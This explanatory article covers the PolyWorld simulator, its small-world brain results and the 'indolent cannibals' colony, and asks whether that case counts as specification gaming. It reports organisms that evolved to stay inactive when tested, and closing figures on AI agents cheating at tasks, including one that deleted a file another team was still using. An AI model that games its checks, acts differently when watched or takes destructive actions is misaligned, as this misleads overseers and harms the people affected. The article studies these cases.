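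Experiments with other simulated creatures gave similar results. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved simple brains over tens of thousands of generations to cross a maze. The minimum complexity they found at each level of fitness rose with fitness. This fits the PolyWorld results well. A capable agent may need some minimum complexity, but an agent can have far more than that and still be useless. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) also found that selection for movement made virtual bodies more complex than chance would.

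### Small-world networks

In *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010), Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues looked for small-world networks in the more complex brains. In a small-world network, neurons form tight local clusters, but any neuron can reach any other in a few steps. Many real nervous systems have this structure. Clusters may help parts of a brain specialize, and short paths may help them coordinate, so a link with neural complexity would make sense.

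The researchers analyzed over half a million evolved networks from ten pairs of normal and lockstep runs. The networks had between 12 and 187 neurons, with an average of 56 neurons and 1,077 connections. Clustering was significantly higher in the normal runs from about step 1,000 to step 11,000, and paths were significantly shorter from about step 1,000 to step 7,000. To combine the two, the researchers defined a "small-world bias", where $CC$ is clustering and $L$ is path length:

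$$\text{SWB} = \frac{CC_{\text{normal}} / CC_{\text{lockstep}}}{L_{\text{normal}} / L_{\text{lockstep}}}$$

If clustering is 20 percent higher in the normal run and paths are 20 percent shorter, the bias is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The actual bias stayed above 1.5 from about step 2,000 to step 7,000, again when the agents were adapting.

Biologists have often explained the layout of real brains by the need to save wiring and space. That need cannot explain the layout of these agents' brains, which used no energy for neurons or connections and took up no space.

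The team invented the small-world bias measure after the standard index, which compares each network with random ones, gave inconsistent results. They reported this openly and said they could have picked a version of the index that looked right. Clustering and path length each show the trend on their own, which makes the use of a new measure less of a worry. Williams also found the trend with a different measure, based on how efficiently signals can travel within neighborhoods and across the whole network. But the way PolyWorld's genes connect neurons in groups favors clustering from the start. Even the lockstep brains were more clustered than random networks, so comparing evolved brains with lockstep ones is more reliable than comparing them with random networks.

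### Later versions and successors

PolyWorld gained new senses, actions and kinds of food over the years. In one series of experiments, all the food moved from one quarter of the world to the next. At first the agents ignored the moves, but they evolved to reach the new patch fairly quickly each time. The last stable release, version 2.6, dates from February 2015.

Recent simulations of this kind run on new programs, usually designed for graphics processors. The 2025 study by Bejjani and colleagues is the closest to PolyWorld. In it, agents with vision evolved better foraging and attacking than agents without it, and did so more reliably in larger worlds. Yaeger could not have tested this with 300 agents and a few runs.

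Other projects differ more from Yaeger's design. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), cells on a grid of 10,000 locations feed, fight and reproduce, each with its own neural network. The project aims to compare ways of changing those networks and passing them on. In *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), each species is a single neural network that competes with others for territory, and constant random disturbance forces it to keep defending that territory. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen and colleagues have evolved creatures that follow chemical trails, but they still describe large-scale, open-ended evolution as a long-term goal.

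## The indolent cannibals: what happened when offspring cost nothing

The indolent cannibals were agents that hardly moved. They stayed near their parents and offspring, mated with, fought and killed one another, and ate the dead. Yaeger wrote that they "solved" the problem of finding energy and mates by shrinking their world almost to a single point. From above, a large colony looked to him like a gridless version of the Game of Life, John Conway's program in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbors.

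For a while Yaeger got only this kind of population, "to the point that it began to worry me", he recalls in *Polyworld Movies*. He had hoped for complex survival strategies, but his agents were surviving by staying in one place.

### Energy from nowhere

The trouble was that parents in those early versions gave their offspring no energy. Instead, the program created a good supply of new energy for each newborn. Parents could therefore produce a newborn worth eating while using almost no energy themselves.

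This example of the flaw uses invented numbers, because Yaeger did not publish the settings of those worlds, and treats each parent's two energy stores as one. Suppose a newborn starts with 60 units of energy, and one of its parents immediately kills it and eats the whole carcass. Mating uses 1 unit from each parent, and the killer uses another 5 on fighting and eating. The killing does not reduce the child's food value. Under the later rule, the child still starts with 60 units, but each parent gives it 30 from its own energy.

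| | Program creates the newborn's energy | Parents supply the newborn's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Killer's gift to the child | 0 | −30 |
| Killer's mating, fighting and eating | −6 | −6 |
| Killer's meal | +60 | +60 |
| Killer's balance | +54 | +24 |
| Other parent's gift and mating | −1 | −31 |
| Balance for the pair | +53 | −7 |

If a newborn starts with $f$ units of energy and the parents use $c$ on mating, fighting and eating, the pair gains $f - c$ under the old rule and loses $c$ under the new one. Increasing $f$ raises the gain under the old rule but doesn't change the loss under the new one, because the parents only get back the energy they gave the newborn.

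The new rule did not remove every reason to kill the young. A parent that kills its child still gains 24 units of energy, at the other parent's expense, and a neighbor that had given the child nothing would gain 55. But a colony cannot live only on energy that its members take from each other, because every mating, fight and meal uses some of it up. It also needs the food that grows in the world, and an agent that never goes anywhere reaches little of that food.

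Under either rule, an agent that ate all its children would leave no descendants, however well fed it was. This limit constrained parents less when they gave up no energy at birth, because they could eat some of their children and use the energy to keep producing others that survived.

The published rules may have left a smaller loophole, because even an agent with little energy leaves a carcass with a preset minimum amount of energy. If the user set that minimum at 40 and a newborn started with only 20, killing it would again create 20 units from nothing. There is no sign that Yaeger's later worlds had such settings, and he could notice energy leaks because the program plotted the difference between the food energy going in and coming out, divided by their sum. In a world that conserved energy, this ratio should settle at zero.

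### What the fix changed

Once parents had to give up some of their own energy, the colonies became much rarer. In the paper, Yaeger reported "only an occasional flare-up near corners of the world", where agents that steered badly tended to collect, sometimes for long periods. On his film page, written years later, he says he still sometimes saw clusters and drifting swarms, but never again the "static, unchanging" populations.

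The two accounts are compatible if the corner colonies eventually broke up, or if they never took over a whole world as the early ones had. Neither account includes a count of colonies before and after the fix, and Yaeger changed the program constantly, so a controlled comparison isn't possible here either. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to expect the effect he saw.

### Colonies without carcasses

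Yaeger also ran a test that popular versions of the story leave out. He changed the program so that dead agents left no food, and colonies of the same kind still evolved. He concluded that the main benefit of living in a colony was "the ready availability of mates" and that the supply of carcasses mattered less. In his 1993 talk, *Polyworld*, he called the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer", and on the film page he wrote that the agents "were more like lazy, umm, maters".

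This is plausible because agents must overlap to mate. Agents in a crowd can mate repeatedly without moving, but one wandering alone across a large plane may seldom touch another.

The test shows that colonies could evolve without food from carcasses. It is weaker evidence that mates mattered more than carcasses when both were available, because carcasses could have been unnecessary and still helped a great deal. Yaeger did not report how often colonies appeared with and without carcasses, how large they grew or how long they lasted, which would help to compare the two benefits. He also did not state how many runs he had made. An earlier draft of his paper contains the same short account of the test, also without numbers.

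He also did not state which birth rule was in force during the test. This matters because if newborns were still getting free energy, a colony might have lived on that energy without any agent eating another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newborn starts with 60 units and uses 0.4 units per step. It can live for 150 steps without food. Agents in Yaeger's large worlds typically had their first offspring at about 100 steps. If each pair produced two surviving children before starving, the colony would replace itself, and each child would bring another 60 free units.

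This is an inference from the rules, and Yaeger did not report seeing it. But if he ran the test under the old birth rule, he removed the cannibalism and left in place the energy that births added without any loss to the parents. Nearby mates would then have been the immediate advantage of staying put, while the added energy made staying put sustainable. That would also explain why making parents supply the energy for births reduced the colonies so sharply, which is a little puzzling if mates were the main attraction.

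If he ran the test under the new rule, his conclusion is much stronger. Births would have taken energy from the parents, and the colonies would have had no carcasses to eat, only whatever food grew within reach, yet the advantage of nearby mates would still have held them together. The flare-ups in corners give his conclusion some support, though those agents may still have been able to eat their dead.

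Four sets of runs could settle the question by comparing births that take energy from the parents with births that don't, each with and without food from carcasses. Yaeger reported no such comparison. On his evidence, it seems fair to accept that the agents did not need to eat each other, and to leave open how much they needed the energy added when births took none from the parents.

### From mates to edible children

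Virgil Griffith, who worked with Yaeger on later versions of PolyWorld, brought the simulator to a wider audience with an hour-long talk at Google in November 2007. The talk, *Polyworld*, was about reaching artificial intelligence by designing worlds and letting minds evolve in them. The recording has more than 200,000 views.

Griffith later told a meeting of science writers in Austin that the agents "were constantly eating their own children", according to Janelle Weaver's report for NASW, the National Association of Science Writers. He called this "an immensely successful solution of exploiting a bug". Weaver described the cause as a programming mistake that made reproduction effortless. (She also credited Griffith with creating the program, which was Yaeger's work.)

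Calling this a bug is imprecise because, as far as Yaeger's accounts show, the program followed the birth rule he had given it, and the mistake was in the rule. PolyWorld also had ordinary bugs. Yaeger mentions in the paper that species had emerged both with and without various errors in the code, though he does not name the species.

Many AI safety researchers will know the story from a list of specification gaming cases kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective without producing the outcome the designer intended. In an April 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the "Indolent Cannibals" entry came from an anonymous contributor. The entry cites Yaeger's 1994 paper as the original source and links to a video of Griffith's Google talk, starting at 30 minutes and 30 seconds.

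The entry correctly identifies the flaw, which was that agents needed energy to survive but used none to give birth. It describes a sedentary species that spent most of its time "mating in order to produce new children which could be eaten". According to the entry, the children could also serve as mates, but only to produce more edible children.

This reverses the order of importance in the paper that the entry cites. Yaeger thought the agents stayed together mainly because mates were close by, and that food from the dead was a lesser benefit. In the entry, mates are a way of getting food. Yaeger does write on the film page that children "became an excellent energy source", which gives the entry some support. But in the same note he calls the agents "maters", and he never suggests that they had children in order to eat them.

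The story lost more detail as it spread. Boing Boing reprinted the entry's description in full, but Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* labeled the case "Infanticide" and reduced it to a species that "evolved to subsist on a diet of its own children". This version omits the mates, and it omits the free energy that any population would need to live on such a diet.

Colonies still evolved when Yaeger made carcasses worthless as food, a change that someone who knew only the popular version might expect to eliminate them. He credited their suppression to making parents give up energy for each birth.

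### Is it specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the block, the arm earned the reward by flipping it upside down, which raised the bottom face.

The cannibals arguably belong in the same category. Krakovna and her colleagues define a task's specification broadly enough to include the training environment as well as the reward, and they include the exploitation of simulator bugs in the category. They attribute such cases to a false assumption by the designer, often about a detail the designer never considered. That fits PolyWorld well, since Yaeger writes that he had "unwittingly" given his agents an easy way to find both mates and energy.

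Krakovna's list contains several other cases of free energy. Karl Sims's virtual creatures got it by clapping their body parts together, because of a flaw in the simulator's collision detection. In a 2013 experiment by Cheney and colleagues, simulated creatures sank into the floor between time steps and gained energy from the force that pushed them out. The developer of a 2018 evolution game had to remove a strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. If these cases belong on the list because creatures got energy that the designer had not meant to supply, the cannibals seem to belong there too.

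It is hard to identify an objective that the cannibals gamed. For a self-sustaining population in PolyWorld, the only test was survival, which is hard to fake. The robot arm got its reward without stacking the blocks, but the cannibals did survive and reproduce. Griffith told the science writers that the objective of PolyWorld was "to survive any way you can", and by that standard the cannibals succeeded completely. Yaeger had hoped for more interesting behavior, but he had not turned that hope into a score or test that his agents could game.

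A system that runs on natural selection can contain such a test. In another case on Krakovna's list, a researcher wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms copied themselves, so he measured each new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stay inactive there, then went on copying themselves outside it. This is specification gaming in the plain sense, because they passed his test while defeating its purpose, whereas the cannibals had no comparable test to pass.

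The start-up fitness function rewarded eating and mating, so in runs that needed it, the score may have favored agents that were already inclined to live like cannibals. But it also rewarded moving and living out a full life span, and agents that sat still and killed each other would have done badly on both. Yaeger did not report the cannibals' scores, or whether the colonies formed during the start-up stage. The colonies he reported were self-sustaining, so they no longer depended on the score.

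There is no evidence that the agents aimed at anything. Their brains had no built-in goal, and their learning rule took no account of food or offspring. This counts against the phrase "in order to" in the list's entry, which implies a purpose. The agents' behavior could still fit the definition, which concerns only behavior and its outcome. A robot arm, for example, can game a reward without having intentions.

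The cannibals are a good example of a flaw in a simulated world, but it is doubtful that they are an example of specification gaming. They qualify only if a designer's unstated assumptions about energy count as part of an objective. PolyWorld later produced a clearer case of specification gaming, when Yaeger selected agents for neural complexity and got agents that spun in small loops.

Present AI agents usually have an explicit objective, because a user has given them a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and its December 2026 results ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file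 that another team was still using.
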